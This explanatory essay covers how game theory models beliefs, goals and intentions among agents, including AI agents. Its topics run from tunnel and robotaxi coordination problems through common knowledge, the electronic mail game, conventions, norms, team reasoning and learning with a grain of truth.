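# How AI agents model themselves and others in games: beliefs, goals, intentions, and the conventions and norms that rest on them

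## Games, beliefs and models of other players

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose outcomes depend on the choices of others. It applies to agents, which are people, programs or anything else that observes, chooses actions and has goals. Agents that share a world do better if they can predict one another, but this is difficult because each agent is trying to predict others that are also trying to predict it.

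Suppose two cars arrive at opposite ends of a tunnel with room for one. The northbound driver should drive in if she expects the other car to wait, and wait if she expects it to come on. The southbound driver has the same problem, and neither can work out what to do from the tunnel alone. The economist Thomas Schelling (1956) raised this question in *An Essay on Bargaining*, asking which of two dynamite trucks backs up when they meet on a road wide enough for one.

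Driverless cars now face this problem on public roads. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁*, described a standoff in Austin, Texas, between robotaxis from Waymo, Zoox and Tesla on a narrow street with cars parked on both sides. According to the person who filmed it, the Waymo kept edging forward while the Tesla tried backing up to make room, but the road was still blocked after several rounds of this. Human drivers would have settled it with a glance or a wave, but the three companies' cars had no way to negotiate. Herger (2026), in *First Robotaxi Triell*, suggests this happened because the companies trained their cars to cope with erratic human drivers, and other robotaxis are erratic in a different way.

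### Two games

In game theory, a game consists of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff function for each player that assigns a number to every combination of actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) uses the pure coordination game as a small example. Suppose the two drivers at the tunnel do not care who goes first, as long as they avoid a standoff. Let A stand for "northbound car first" and B for "southbound car first". Each driver chooses A or B, and the first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

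| | Column player: A | Column player: B |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player: A** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row player: B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is the action that gives an agent the highest expected payoff, given what it believes the others will do. If the row player thinks the column player will choose A with probability *p*, then her expected payoff is *p* from A and 1 − *p* from B, so A is the best response whenever *p* is above one half. The table doesn't determine *p*, so she has to base it on something else, such as past encounters, a sign at the tunnel mouth, or a guess about what the other driver expects her to do.

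A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. Both players choosing A is one, and both choosing B is another. In a third, each player chooses by tossing a fair coin, which is an example of a mixed strategy. Both actions are worth one half against a coin-tosser, so neither player gains by switching, yet the players end up in a standoff half the time. An equilibrium can therefore be a poor outcome. When there are several equilibria, the definition doesn't determine which one is played, but a convention often does. A convention is a regularity that people follow because others do, though a different one would have served as well. Players don't have to reason their way to an equilibrium, since they can also reach it through habit or trial and error.

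In the prisoner's dilemma, the players' interests partly conflict. Each player cooperates or defects.

| | Column player: cooperate | Column player: defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player: cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row player: defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates with probability *q*, the expected payoff is 3*q* for cooperating and 5*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 4*q*, for defecting. Defecting therefore yields 1 + *q* more, whatever *q* is. Two players who both see this defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. In a single round, a better forecast of the other player doesn't change one's best response, whereas at the tunnel it can.

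When a game is repeated, players again need to predict each other, because which plan is better depends on the other player's. A strategy in a game with several moves is a complete plan, with an action for every situation that might come up. The well-known strategy tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, a player who always defects earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14, while one who always cooperates earns 30. Against a player who always defects, always defecting earns 10 and always cooperating earns 0.

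Real situations don't come with payoff tables, and small differences in payoffs can change which game is being played. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) treats a narrowed road as a prisoner's dilemma. Two cars can pass each other if both slow down, but each driver is tempted to push on and make the other brake. This is a prisoner's dilemma only if braking for a pushy driver is worse than a stalemate (0 against 1 in the table). If a driver would rather give way than get stuck, the game is different, and that driver's best choice again depends on what they expect the other to do.

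### Beliefs, goals and intentions

Game theory has a precise counterpart for each of the terms belief, goal and intention. A belief is a probability distribution over what the other players will do or what sort of players they are. A goal is a payoff function, and an intention is a planned strategy. *A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same definitions. In its framework, an agent's goal is included in the rewards it collects, and its intention is the policy it follows to pursue them. The agent uses its beliefs to infer the intentions of others, whose rewards it may not know.

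Translating beliefs into probabilities and goals into payoffs makes calculation possible, but each translation loses or adds information. People hold beliefs that contradict one another, which a probability distribution cannot represent, and the distribution also leaves out their reasons for those beliefs. A payoff function ranks every possible outcome, including many that the agent has never thought about. For example, a driver who wants to get home by six may have no settled view on how much risk of a dented bumper is worth taking to save ten minutes.

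Describing players only by their strategies loses the most information about their intentions. A driver who brakes to let another car through also delays the car behind. Her strategy, "brake", is the same whether she intended the delay or merely accepted it. Kleiman-Weiner points out in *Précis for “Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence”* that moral judgement needs this distinction between intended outcomes and side effects.

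An everyday intention also involves some commitment to carrying it out, which a strategy need not. This difference usually doesn't matter. Kuhn's theorem of 1953 shows that for players who remember all their own past moves, the best overall plan is also the one they would reach by choosing afresh at every step. Piccione and Rubinstein's example of the absent-minded driver, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows how the difference can matter when players forget. A driver wants to leave the motorway at the second exit, which is worth 4 to him. Taking the first exit is worth 0, and driving past both is worth 1. He cannot tell the exits apart or remember whether he has already passed one. If he plans beforehand and doesn't randomise, his best plan is to drive past both exits and get 1. But when he reaches an exit, he reasons that, since he planned to drive on, it is equally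 likely to be the first or the second, so turning off is now worth ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2. He therefore wants to abandon his plan, even though he thinks he might be at the second exit only because he would have followed that plan at the first.

### Reacting to behaviour, and modelling a mind

A belief can be about another belief, and its order is the number of beliefs in the chain, counting itself. A northbound driver's belief that "the other car will wait" is first order. "The other driver believes I will wait" is second order, and "she believes that I believe she will wait" is third. Schelling has a bargainer reason about why the other man will not give in: "He thinks I will because he thinks I think he thinks so". Since the bargainer believes this, the part after "because" is a fourth-order belief. Level-k models, in which each player reasons one step further than it supposes the others do,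 are a standard way to measure how many steps people actually reason.

An agent can also act without predicting what others will do, like a car that brakes whenever something comes within ten metres. A more sophisticated agent may use an opponent model, which is an internal prediction of how another player chooses. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) traces the name to chess and similar games, though researchers use it for partners as well as rivals. A simple example is "fictitious play", a method from 1951 in which each player counts how often the other has chosen each action and uses the frequencies as the forecast. If the southbound car has waited eight times out of ten, the other car predicts that it will wait with probability 0.8.

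Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and intentions to others and to use them to predict what they do. Harré (2022) argues in *What Can Game Theory Tell Us about an AI ‘Theory of Mind’?* that an agent begins to do this when it stops treating the other as a thing with certain habits and starts treating it as something with an inner structure perhaps like its own. The two approaches may predict the same thing in a familiar situation, but their predictions differ when something changes. Suppose the southbound driver waited eight times out of ten because a hedge blocked her view of the tunnel, and this morning somebody cut the hedge down. The frequency count still gives a 0.8 probability that she waits, while a model of what she can see, and therefore of what she believes, gives a different prediction before she has moved.

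Kleiman-Weiner makes a related criticism of tit-for-tat. It responds to what the other player did without considering why, and it is defined for one particular game, so an agent that learns to cooperate in that game learns nothing about being generous in a slightly different one. In his simulations, every encounter had new options and new costs, yet agents that inferred their partners' motives and preferred to help those who shared their own strategy still evolved to cooperate. They also beat the standard reactive strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the game those strategies were designed for.

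Albrecht and Stone note, however, that methods for inferring another agent's goals and plans often predict its next action less precisely than methods that predict actions directly. For example, we may know that a driver wants to get through the tunnel without knowing whether she will flash her lights first.

### Why an agent has to consider itself

If other players choose their actions by predicting yours, their expectations of you affect your outcome. Schelling gives the example of a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, so he would walk away, and a seller who knows this does best to accept $16,000. The buyer gains by giving up options, but only if the seller knows about the bet.

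Other players can take advantage of an agent that they know will yield. In *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It’s Not Just Her*, a driver told InsideEVs that she goes ahead of Waymo's cars even when they have the right of way, because she knows they will stop. Waymo has since tried to make its cars "confidently assertive", as a manager puts it in Futurism's *Places To Be*, because their earlier caution caused disruptions. If other drivers notice the change, they will have less reason to cut in. To foresee such reactions, an agent needs beliefs about how others see it, which are second-order beliefs.

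### How artificial agents choose

A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. It has a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and it shifts the policy towards actions that led to more reward, including later reward, which usually gets less weight. In the coordination game it might begin by valuing A and B at 0.5 each, try A, meet a partner who also chose A, and move its estimate for A a tenth of the way towards the payoff of 1, to 0.55. It then favours A in the next round. Two such agents can settle on A without either holding any belief about the other. Each treats the other as part of its environment, which causes no problem while the other's policy stays fixed. As Zhu and colleagues explain, the game then reduces to an ordinary one-agent problem, and solving it yields a best response. If the other agent is also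 learning, the problem keeps changing while the first agent is solving it. Plain reinforcement learning does not include an explicit opponent model, though designers can add one.

A language-model agent is built on a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next, then trained further, often with reinforcement learning, to follow instructions and complete tasks. To play a game, it receives a description of the rules, its role and the moves so far. It then writes a continuation, drawing each piece of text from a probability distribution and usually reasoning before it gives a move, which a surrounding program extracts and carries out. It does not have to store a payoff function or a value of *p*. Its goal comes partly from training and partly from the prompt. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) assigned agents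 to be selfish, cooperative, or fair with a slight lean towards themselves. The agents played prisoner's dilemmas with 1,152 human participants, who could exchange messages before each round. Only the fair agents drew as much cooperation as human partners did, although they occasionally broke their promises. The cooperative agents drew less cooperation even though they always kept their promises.

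### What the evidence can show

A proof shows what is true of every agent that meets its assumptions, but those assumptions tend to be demanding. According to the encyclopedia article *Game Theory*, equilibrium predictions normally require the structure of the game and the rationality of the players to be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end. Two drivers at a tunnel have probably never met that standard. Still, only a proof can show that something is impossible, or that it holds in games nobody has tried.

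When people are paid to play games in experiments, their choices do not reveal the beliefs behind them, so Karpus and colleagues also asked participants what they expected their partner to do. Earlier experiments had found that people were more willing to exploit machines than humans, even when they expected both to be equally cooperative. From the choices alone, this would have looked like distrust. In the team's study, participants in the United States cooperated less with artificial agents than with humans, while participants in Japan cooperated equally with both. Most earlier work of this kind had recruited in Western countries, so its findings may not hold elsewhere.

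Because researchers build the agents in a simulation, they can inspect the agents' beliefs, remove the part that models others, and run the simulation again. This is the clearest way to test whether modelling others causes coordination, but it only shows what happens in the world the researchers built. In Kleiman-Weiner's simulations, for example, selection could favour only strategies that he had included.

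Tests of language models cost little, so a researcher can repeat one thousands of times with a single word changed. But the prisoner's dilemma and its textbook solution appear often in the text these models learned from, so a correct answer may be recall, and the reasoning a model writes out may not be what produced its move. Researchers can also study a model's internal activity, for example by training a simple classifier on it to recover what a character in a story believes. If the classifier succeeds, the information is present somewhere in the model. To learn whether the model uses that information, researchers have to alter the activity and see whether the answer changes. Both steps need access to the model's internals, which the companies with the strongest models mostly don't share, so outside researchers do this work largely on weaker models that anyone can download.

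## Theory: what coordination, conventions and norms require players to believe

In some cases, one belief about the other driver's next move is enough for the two drivers to coordinate at the tunnel, but in others no finite chain of beliefs about each other's beliefs is enough.

### Types

Ann is the northbound driver and Bob is the southbound driver. A complete description of Ann would seem to need a list of what she believes about Bob, what she believes he believes about her, and so on without end. The economist John Harsanyi called this "an infinite regress in reciprocal expectation" and blamed it for the slow progress of the theory of games with incomplete information, in a passage that Ely and Pęski (2006) quote in *Hierarchies of belief and interim rationalizability*. He found a way round the regress in three papers of 1967–68.

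Harsanyi's solution was to give each player a set of possible types. Each type is a label to which the modeller attaches a belief about the other player's type and about anything else the player is unsure of, such as the other's payoffs or action. Bob's type comes with a belief about Ann's type, which comes with a belief about Bob's, so a small table of types generates the endless list of beliefs about beliefs.

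Suppose southbound cars have always gone first at the tunnel (B), and everyone has heard that the council may switch to northbound first (A). Last night it sent out a text message announcing the change, but the message didn't reach every driver. Those who got it choose A and the others choose B. Ann and Bob then have two types each, with the same beliefs for both drivers:

| Type | Chooses | Probability that the other driver got the message | Probability that the other driver did not |
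|---|---|---|---|
| Got the message | A | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Did not get it | B | 0.3 | 0.7 |

If Ann got the message, her first-order belief is that Bob will choose A with probability 0.8, so A is her best response. Her second-order belief covers his action and his belief together. She gives probability 0.8 to "Bob chooses A, and thinks I will choose A with probability 0.8", and 0.2 to "Bob chooses B, and thinks I will choose A with probability 0.3". The two have to go together because, as Siniscalchi (2007) explains in *Epistemic Game Theory*, Ann can only judge whether Bob is rational if she knows which belief goes with which action. Here each action is a best response to the belief paired with it, so she is certain that he is rational.

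A table like this would be a poor tool if it ruled out beliefs that people could hold. Mertens and Zamir (1985), in *Formulation of Bayesian analysis for games with incomplete information*, removed this worry by building a single space that holds every consistent hierarchy of beliefs. Siniscalchi describes a later version of the construction, which starts from all conceivable infinite lists of beliefs. It first removes lists that contradict themselves, such as one in which Ann's first-order belief gives A a probability of 0.8 but her second-order belief implies 0.6. It then removes lists in which Ann gives any probability to Bob's beliefs being inconsistent, then those in which she gives any probability to Bob doubting her consistency, and so on. Each remaining list corresponds to exactly one belief about Bob's action and Bob's own remaining list. The lists can therefore serve as types, and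 together they form a "universal type space" into which every other type space fits.

Even a full hierarchy of beliefs can leave out something that affects behaviour. In Ely and Pęski's example, two players succeed by choosing the same action in one state of the world and different actions in another. The states are equally likely, and each player gets 1 for success, -10 for failure and 0 for choosing a safe action. Without further information, both play safe. In a second version, each player also receives a private card marked plus or minus, and the cards match exactly when the state calls for matching actions. One card alone carries no information about the state, so the cards change neither the players' beliefs about the state nor their beliefs about each other's beliefs about it. Yet if both players choose one action on a plus and the other on a minus, they succeed every time.

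### Common knowledge

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, gave common knowledge its formal definition. Start with a set of possible states of the world. Each player's information divides the states into cells, and the player cannot tell the states within a cell apart. An event E is a set of states, and player *i* knows E if every state in her current cell belongs to E. If *P*ᵢ(ω) is her cell at state ω, then the states at which she knows E are

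*K*ᵢ(E) = {ω : *P*ᵢ(ω) ⊆ E}.

Let *K*(E) be the set of states at which all players know E. Then E is common knowledge at the states that belong to *K*(E), *K*(*K*(E)), and every further set in the series. A quicker way to check is to follow paths from the true state, where each step stays within one of Ann's or Bob's cells. E is common knowledge if no path leaves E.

### The electronic mail game

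Even a very long path out of E can matter. Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed that players with a large but finite number of levels of "I know that you know" can behave very differently from players with common knowledge.

In one version, Ann and Bob have a boat that takes two people to sail. On a calm day, sailing together gives each of them a payoff of 2. Going to the harbour gives a payoff of −3 if the sea is rough or the other person doesn't turn up, and staying at home gives 0. The sea is calm on 40% of days, and only Ann can see whether it is. When it is calm, her computer e-mails Bob's, his confirms, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on, all automatically. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one is lost. Ann and Bob each see only how many messages their own computer has sent.

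1. If Ann's computer has sent nothing, the sea is rough and she stays at home.
2. If Bob has received nothing, then either the sea is rough (60% of days) or it is calm and the first message got lost (1% of 40%, or 0.4% of days). The sea is therefore rough with a probability of over 99%, and he stays at home.
3. If Ann has sent one message and heard nothing back, then either her message got lost (probability 0.01) or Bob's confirmation did (0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099). The chance that it was hers is 0.01/0.0199, or 50.25%, and in that case Bob stays at home by step 2. Even if he would certainly come otherwise, going is worth 0.4975 × 2 − 0.5025 × 3 = −0.51 to her. She stays at home, although she knows the sea is calm.
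4. If Bob has sent one confirmation and heard nothing more, then either his confirmation got lost or Ann's reply did, with the same odds as before. If it was his confirmation, Ann stays at home by step 3, so he does too.

The same step repeats for every number of messages. On an average calm day the computers send 100 e-mails, and then Ann and Bob both stay at home.

Aumann's definition shows what is missing. Number the states by how many messages the two computers have sent in total, with 0 for a rough sea. Ann cannot tell state 1 from state 2, or 3 from 4. Bob cannot tell 0 from 1, or 2 from 3. From state 4, a path runs through Ann's cell to 3, through Bob's to 2, through Ann's to 1 and through Bob's to 0, where the sea is rough. Such a path exists from every state, so it is never common knowledge that the sea is calm. After twenty messages, "everyone knows that everyone knows…" holds to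 nineteen levels and fails at the twentieth. If Ann and Bob were standing on the beach together, the calm sea would be common knowledge and sailing would be an equilibrium. (Staying at home would be one too, since neither can sail alone.)

People can sometimes coordinate without common knowledge, depending on how their messages travel. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"*, a mediator informs both players in the same way, and they can coordinate as long as messages rarely fail. Suppose the harbour master e-mails Ann and Bob separately on calm days, again with a 1% chance of losing each message. If each goes whenever the e-mail arrives, going has an expected payoff of 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 3 = 1.95 for someone who has received it. They go sailing even though neither can be sure that the other knows the sea is calm, which is fewer levels of knowledge than three of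 Rubinstein's e-mails would give them. The harbour master's e-mail leaves each of them 99% confident that the other will come, whereas under Rubinstein's rules a missing reply makes it about even odds that the other person is one message behind. However, *Faulty Communication* extends Rubinstein's result to more realistic timing of messages, and to larger groups whose members meet publicly but never all at once.

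### What a Nash equilibrium requires

Nash equilibrium between two players does not require common knowledge, as Aumann and Brandenburger show in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (1995). Economists, including Aumann and Brandenburger by their own account, used to write that it did. One case follows directly from the definition of Nash equilibrium. If every player is rational, knows her own payoffs and knows what the others will do, then each chooses a best response, so their choices form a Nash equilibrium.

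Usually players have only probabilities to go on. Aumann and Brandenburger call a player's probability distribution over the others' actions her conjecture, and they count a player as knowing anything to which she gives probability 1. Two players' conjectures form a Nash equilibrium if both players know

- both payoff functions,
- that both of them are rational, and
- each other's conjectures.

Ann doesn't also have to know that Bob knows her conjecture.

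The tunnel example shows how the proof works. Suppose Ann thinks that Bob will choose A with probability 0.8, and Bob knows this. He also knows her payoffs and that she is rational, so he is certain she will choose A. Ann knows that he is certain and that he is rational, so she should be certain that he will choose A, which contradicts the 0.8. Only three pairs of conjectures avoid such a contradiction, and they are the game's three equilibria: both drivers certain of A, both certain of B, and both at fifty-fifty. In the fifty-fifty case, Ann and Bob meet every condition but may still end up in a standoff, because the theorem guarantees only that their beliefs are in equilibrium, not that their actions will match.

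For three or more players, Aumann and Brandenburger need stronger conditions. All the players must still know the payoffs and know that everyone is rational, but their conjectures must now be common knowledge. The players must also share a common prior, meaning that their probabilities differ only because they have received different information.

Adding a third player creates two problems. Two players may disagree about the third, which makes it unclear what strategy to assign to that player. A player may also think that the other two players' actions are linked, whereas a Nash equilibrium treats them as independent. Aumann and Brandenburger give an example in which Rowena and Colin each show heads or tails, and Matt can bet that the coins match. The bet pays him 3 for a match and nothing otherwise, and not betting pays 2. In the game's only Nash equilibrium, the coins are fair and independent,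 so the bet pays 1.5 on average and Matt declines it. But if he thinks a match has probability ¾, while still giving each coin an even chance of heads, he expects 2.25 from the bet and takes it. All three players are then rational, know one another's conjectures and agree about each single player, yet they are not in equilibrium. The same failure can occur with any finite number of levels of mutual knowledge.

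Common knowledge of the conjectures, together with a common prior, removes both problems. Aumann proved in 1976 that two people with the same prior cannot hold different probabilities for an event if those probabilities are common knowledge. This rules out disagreement about a third player, and the 1995 proof shows that the suspected links between players also disappear. Neither problem arises with two players, because each has only one opponent and is the only one forming a conjecture about that opponent.

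These conditions offer only a limited explanation of Nash equilibrium. The common prior is contested, and *Rationality and knowledge in game theory* gives this assumption as one reason for dissatisfaction with this justification of Nash equilibrium. Requiring a player to know another's conjecture is also demanding. Aumann and Brandenburger give the example of a car buyer who knows the salesman's statistics on how customers bargain, but they add that they don't want to make too much of the story. They also stress that players may "blunder" into an equilibrium without knowing much of anything.

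### Conventions and signals

A convention is one way for strangers to know each other's conjectures. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis defined it for a situation that keeps recurring in some population. A regularity R is a convention if, in almost every instance of the situation:

- almost everyone conforms to R;
- almost everyone expects almost everyone else to conform to R;
- almost everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
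- almost everyone prefers that any one more person conform to R, given that almost everyone else does;
- almost everyone would prefer that any one more person conform to some other regularity R′, incompatible with R, if almost everyone else conformed to R′.

All of this must also be common knowledge in the population. "Northbound cars go first" meets the last condition on the list because "southbound cars go first" would have worked as well. For Lewis, a convention can begin with an explicit agreement, a precedent, or what Schelling called a focal point, an option that stands out to everyone for reasons other than the payoffs. (People do find focal points in experiments.) Each time the drivers conform, they have more reason to expect each other to conform next time.

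The common-knowledge clause is the hardest to satisfy. Two reinforcement-learning agents that have settled on A by trial and error follow a regularity that could easily have been B, but they may have no expectations about each other at all. By Lewis's definition they have no convention. This definition seems too strict for studying how such regularities arise, since they are stable as long as each agent would lose out by departing from them.

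Drivers can also coordinate through a signal. Here are two cars at a crossroads:

| | Column player: go | Column player: wait |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player: go** | −8, −8 | 2, 0 |
| **Row player: wait** | 0, 2 | 0, 0 |

In two equilibria, one car always goes and the other always waits, which is unfair to the driver who waits. In a third, each car goes with probability 1/5. The expected payoff from going is then (1/5 × −8) + (4/5 × 2) = 0, the same as from waiting, and the cars crash 4% of the time.

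Suppose a traffic light shows green to one driver and red to the other, and each driver gets green half the time. A driver with a red light expects the other to go, so waiting gives her 0 and going would give her −8. A driver with a green light expects the other to wait, so going gives her 2 and waiting would give her 0. Neither gains by disobeying, nobody crashes, and each driver gets 1 on average. This is a correlated equilibrium, which Aumann introduced in 1974. It is a probability distribution over combinations of actions, such that a player who learns only her own action does best to follow it if the others follow theirs. Two drivers who randomise separately cannot produce the light's pattern, because if each goes half the time, both will sometimes go at once.

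A driver at a green light only has to believe that the cross traffic has a red light and will stop, which is a first-order belief. In theory, correlated equilibrium also requires players to know less than Nash equilibrium does. Aumann proved in 1987 that players with a common prior will be in a correlated equilibrium if their rationality is common knowledge, even if they don't know each other's conjectures.

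### Norms

At the tunnel and at the traffic light, breaking the rule hurts the person who breaks it. Many social rules are different, because each person would gain by breaking them while the others comply. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri analyses these rules as norms in *The Grammar of Society* (2006). In her account, a norm exists in a group if enough people know the rule and have a conditional preference for following it, meaning that they prefer to follow it provided they have two expectations. The empirical expectation is that enough other people follow the rule. The normative expectation is that enough other people think everyone should follow it, and may be prepared to punish those who don't.

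An empirical expectation is a first-order belief about how others behave. A normative expectation is a second-order belief about what others believe one should do. A norm can therefore exist without anyone following it. Everybody at a bus stop might be willing to queue if the others did, but expect them to push. Changing those expectations could produce a queue without changing anyone's preferences. A convention requires only the empirical expectation. If Ann expects Bob to drive on the left, she has reason to do the same whether or not he thinks she should.

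Bicchieri also puts norms into payoffs. When a player breaks a norm that the others are following, her payoff falls by *k* times the largest loss that the breach causes to anyone else, where *k* measures how much the norm matters to her. The deduction may stand for guilt or for punishment. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, someone who defects against a cooperator cuts that person's payoff from 3 to 0. If *k* is 1, the defector loses the same amount and gets 2 instead of 5:

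| | Column player: cooperate | Column player: defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player: cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Row player: defect** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

When both defect, neither breaks a norm that the other follows, so both still get 1. Cooperating is now the best response to a cooperator, and defecting is still the best response to a defector. The dilemma has become a coordination game with two equilibria in which nobody randomises. If the other player cooperates with probability *q*, the expected payoff is 3*q* from cooperating and 1 + *q* from defecting, so a player should cooperate when *q* is above one half. In the original dilemma, defecting was better for every value of *q*. Cooperating is the best response to a cooperator only if 5 − 3*k* is less than 3, so a player whose *k* is below ⅔ will defect whatever she expects the other to do.

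A fine of 3 on every defection would instead make cooperating the best choice whatever the other player did, since mutual defection would then give each player −2 and defecting against a cooperator would also gain less than cooperating. If the fine is reliably enforced, players don't have to predict each other's choices. They still have to under a norm, and they may also have to predict whether anyone will punish defection, since punishing often lowers the punisher's own payoff.

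### Reasoning as "we"

Lewis and Bicchieri both start from individuals who respond to what they expect of others. The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden argued that this starting point fails even in a very easy game. Two players each choose High or Low. They get 2 each if both choose High, 1 each if both choose Low, and nothing if they differ. High seems the obvious choice, but it is Ann's best response only if she thinks Bob will choose it with probability above one third. If she believes he will choose Low because he believes she will, Low is best for her. Both choosing Low is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and the theory of best responses does not rule it out.

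In team reasoning, Ann asks "what should we do?" instead of "what should I do, given what Bob will do?" She finds the combination of actions that is best for the two of them, which is High and High, and does her part. The same reasoning leads to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

Team reasoning still requires some beliefs about the other player. Bacharach thought that people reason as a team when they see a situation as a problem for "us", and that a team reasoner should allow for the chance that others don't see it that way. In Sugden's version, a team reasoner does her part only if she has reason to believe that the others reason as she does. Bob may want the same assurance about Ann, in which case the players again need beliefs about each other's beliefs. Team reasoning also doesn't determine a choice in the tunnel example, where A and B are equally good for the pair.

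Virtual bargaining, a theory that the psychologists Jennifer Misyak and Nick Chater developed with colleagues, has a better chance there. Each person imagines what the two of them would agree on if they could negotiate. If the answer is obvious to both, each can do their part without speaking. Chater (2023), in *How could we make a social robot?*, illustrates this with an experiment by Misyak's team. One player, the sender, knows which of three boxes hold bananas and which hold scorpions. Bananas earn points for both players, and scorpions lose points for both. The sender can put a single token on one box, and the receiver then decides which boxes to open.

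When both players know that there is one banana and two scorpions, the sender marks the banana. All six one-to-one mappings from token positions to banana positions would carry the same information, but marking the banana is the one the players would obviously agree on. When there are two bananas and one scorpion, senders typically switch at once to marking the scorpion, and receivers open the other two boxes. The token's meaning reverses even though the experimenters paired the players anonymously and changed the pairs on every trial, so no pair had any shared history. If the receiver can open only one box, senders go back to marking a banana.

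The experiment also shows that players kept track of each other's knowledge. Senders reversed the signal much less often when they knew the receiver hadn't been told how many bananas there were. So thinking as "we" didn't replace theory of mind in this task, and a sender with no model of the receiver's knowledge would have confused her partner.

Chater accepts that virtual bargaining itself relies on common knowledge, because two people who draw on different private information will imagine different bargains. He suggests that people treat whatever they know as common knowledge by default, then exclude what they can tell is private. On this view, people don't reason step by step from "I know" to "I know that you know". The theory still lacks an account of what people would agree on when their interests conflict, and Chater says that game theory doesn't yet provide one. Virtual bargaining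 does offer a possible explanation of where conventions come from. Each improvised agreement becomes a precedent for the next, as when a charades gesture for King Kong later serves for other film monsters and gradually becomes simpler.

### Can anyone hold infinitely many beliefs?

Nobody has thought through an infinite series of beliefs about beliefs, and most people lose track after a few levels. If coordination required such a series, humans could not coordinate.

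Lewis replied that common knowledge concerns what people have reason to believe, not a list of steps in anyone's head. When Ann and Bob look at the calm sea together, each sees that the other sees it. Either of them could then work out whether she knows that he knows that she knows, though they may never have considered the question. Aumann and Brandenburger make a similar point about types. They compare a system of types, which organises the analyst's description of what players do and believe, to a computer's operating system. The players needn't be aware of the system.

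This is convincing when everyone is looking at the same sea, but less so in the electronic mail game, where the argument for staying at home after 100 messages goes through every level in turn. If Ann and Bob never think about the fortieth level, we have no reason to expect them to act on it.

Another reply is to extend Harsanyi's types to players who reason only to a finite depth, as Kets (2021) does in *Bounded Reasoning and Higher-Order Uncertainty*. Suppose Ann thinks about what Bob will do and about what he believes she will do, but no further. Kets represents this by having Ann not distinguish between types of Bob that differ only in their higher-order beliefs, so her own beliefs stop at the second order. Every hierarchy, finite or infinite, can still appear as a type in some type space of this kind, though no single space contains them all. Unlike in a level-k model, Ann doesn't have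 to think that Bob reasons less deeply than she does.

Limited depth of reasoning can even help players coordinate. In the boat example, suppose a level-0 player goes to the harbour whenever he or she knows that the sea is calm, and a player at each higher level best-responds to a player one level below. At level 1, Ann goes once her computer has sent two messages, because the second replies to Bob's confirmation and so tells her that he knows. By the same reasoning, at level 3 Ann goes once her computer has sent three messages, and Bob goes once his has sent two. The exchange gets that far on 96% of calm days, so two level-3 players nearly always sail on such days, while two players who reason without limit never do. This result depends on what level-0 players do. If they always stayed at home, players at every higher level would too.

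An observer who sees Ann set off after her third message can't tell why she stopped reasoning where she did. *Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes two explanations, a hard limit on how far a player can reason and her beliefs about the other players. Ann may be unable to take a fourth step, or she may be able to take many more but expect Bob to stop sooner. In the second case, she would stay at home if she learned that Bob reasons as far as she does.

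## Theory: agents that include themselves in what they predict

If Ann and Bob meet at the tunnel every morning, they can learn by watching each other, without having to work out in advance how deeply the other reasons. But to forecast Bob's next move, Ann needs a model of how he learns from her moves. Bob is also modelling how she learns from his, so her model of him has to include a model of herself, and so on without end.

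More computing power does not end this regress. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) illustrates it with two programs that play matching pennies. Each shows heads or tails, and the first wins if the coins match, while the second wins if they differ. Suppose each program has the other's code and unlimited time. If each tries to predict the other by running it, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and neither ever finishes. A cleverer method of prediction would fail too. If the first program were certain to show heads, the second would foresee this and show tails, and the first would foresee that and show tails instead. Programs that read each other's code can still cooperate in some other games.

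### Learning from a grain of truth

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, found a condition under which players can resolve the regress by learning from repeated play. Each player starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the strategies the other might be following, and plays a best response to it. After every round, she uses Bayes' rule to shift probability towards the strategies that best fit the other's moves. Her prior contains a grain of truth if it gives a positive probability, however small, to the other player's actual strategy. If both priors contain a grain of truth, the players' predictions of future play eventually become arbitrarily accurate, and their play comes arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

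Suppose Ann assigns 1% to "Bob always chooses A" and 99% to "Bob tosses a fair coin every morning", and Bob believes the same about her. The first hypothesis makes A slightly more likely than B, so both choose A every morning, as that hypothesis predicts. Under the coin hypothesis, ten mornings of A have a probability of 1/1024. After ten mornings, Ann's probability that Bob always chooses A is therefore 0.01/(0.01 + 0.99/1024), or about 91%.

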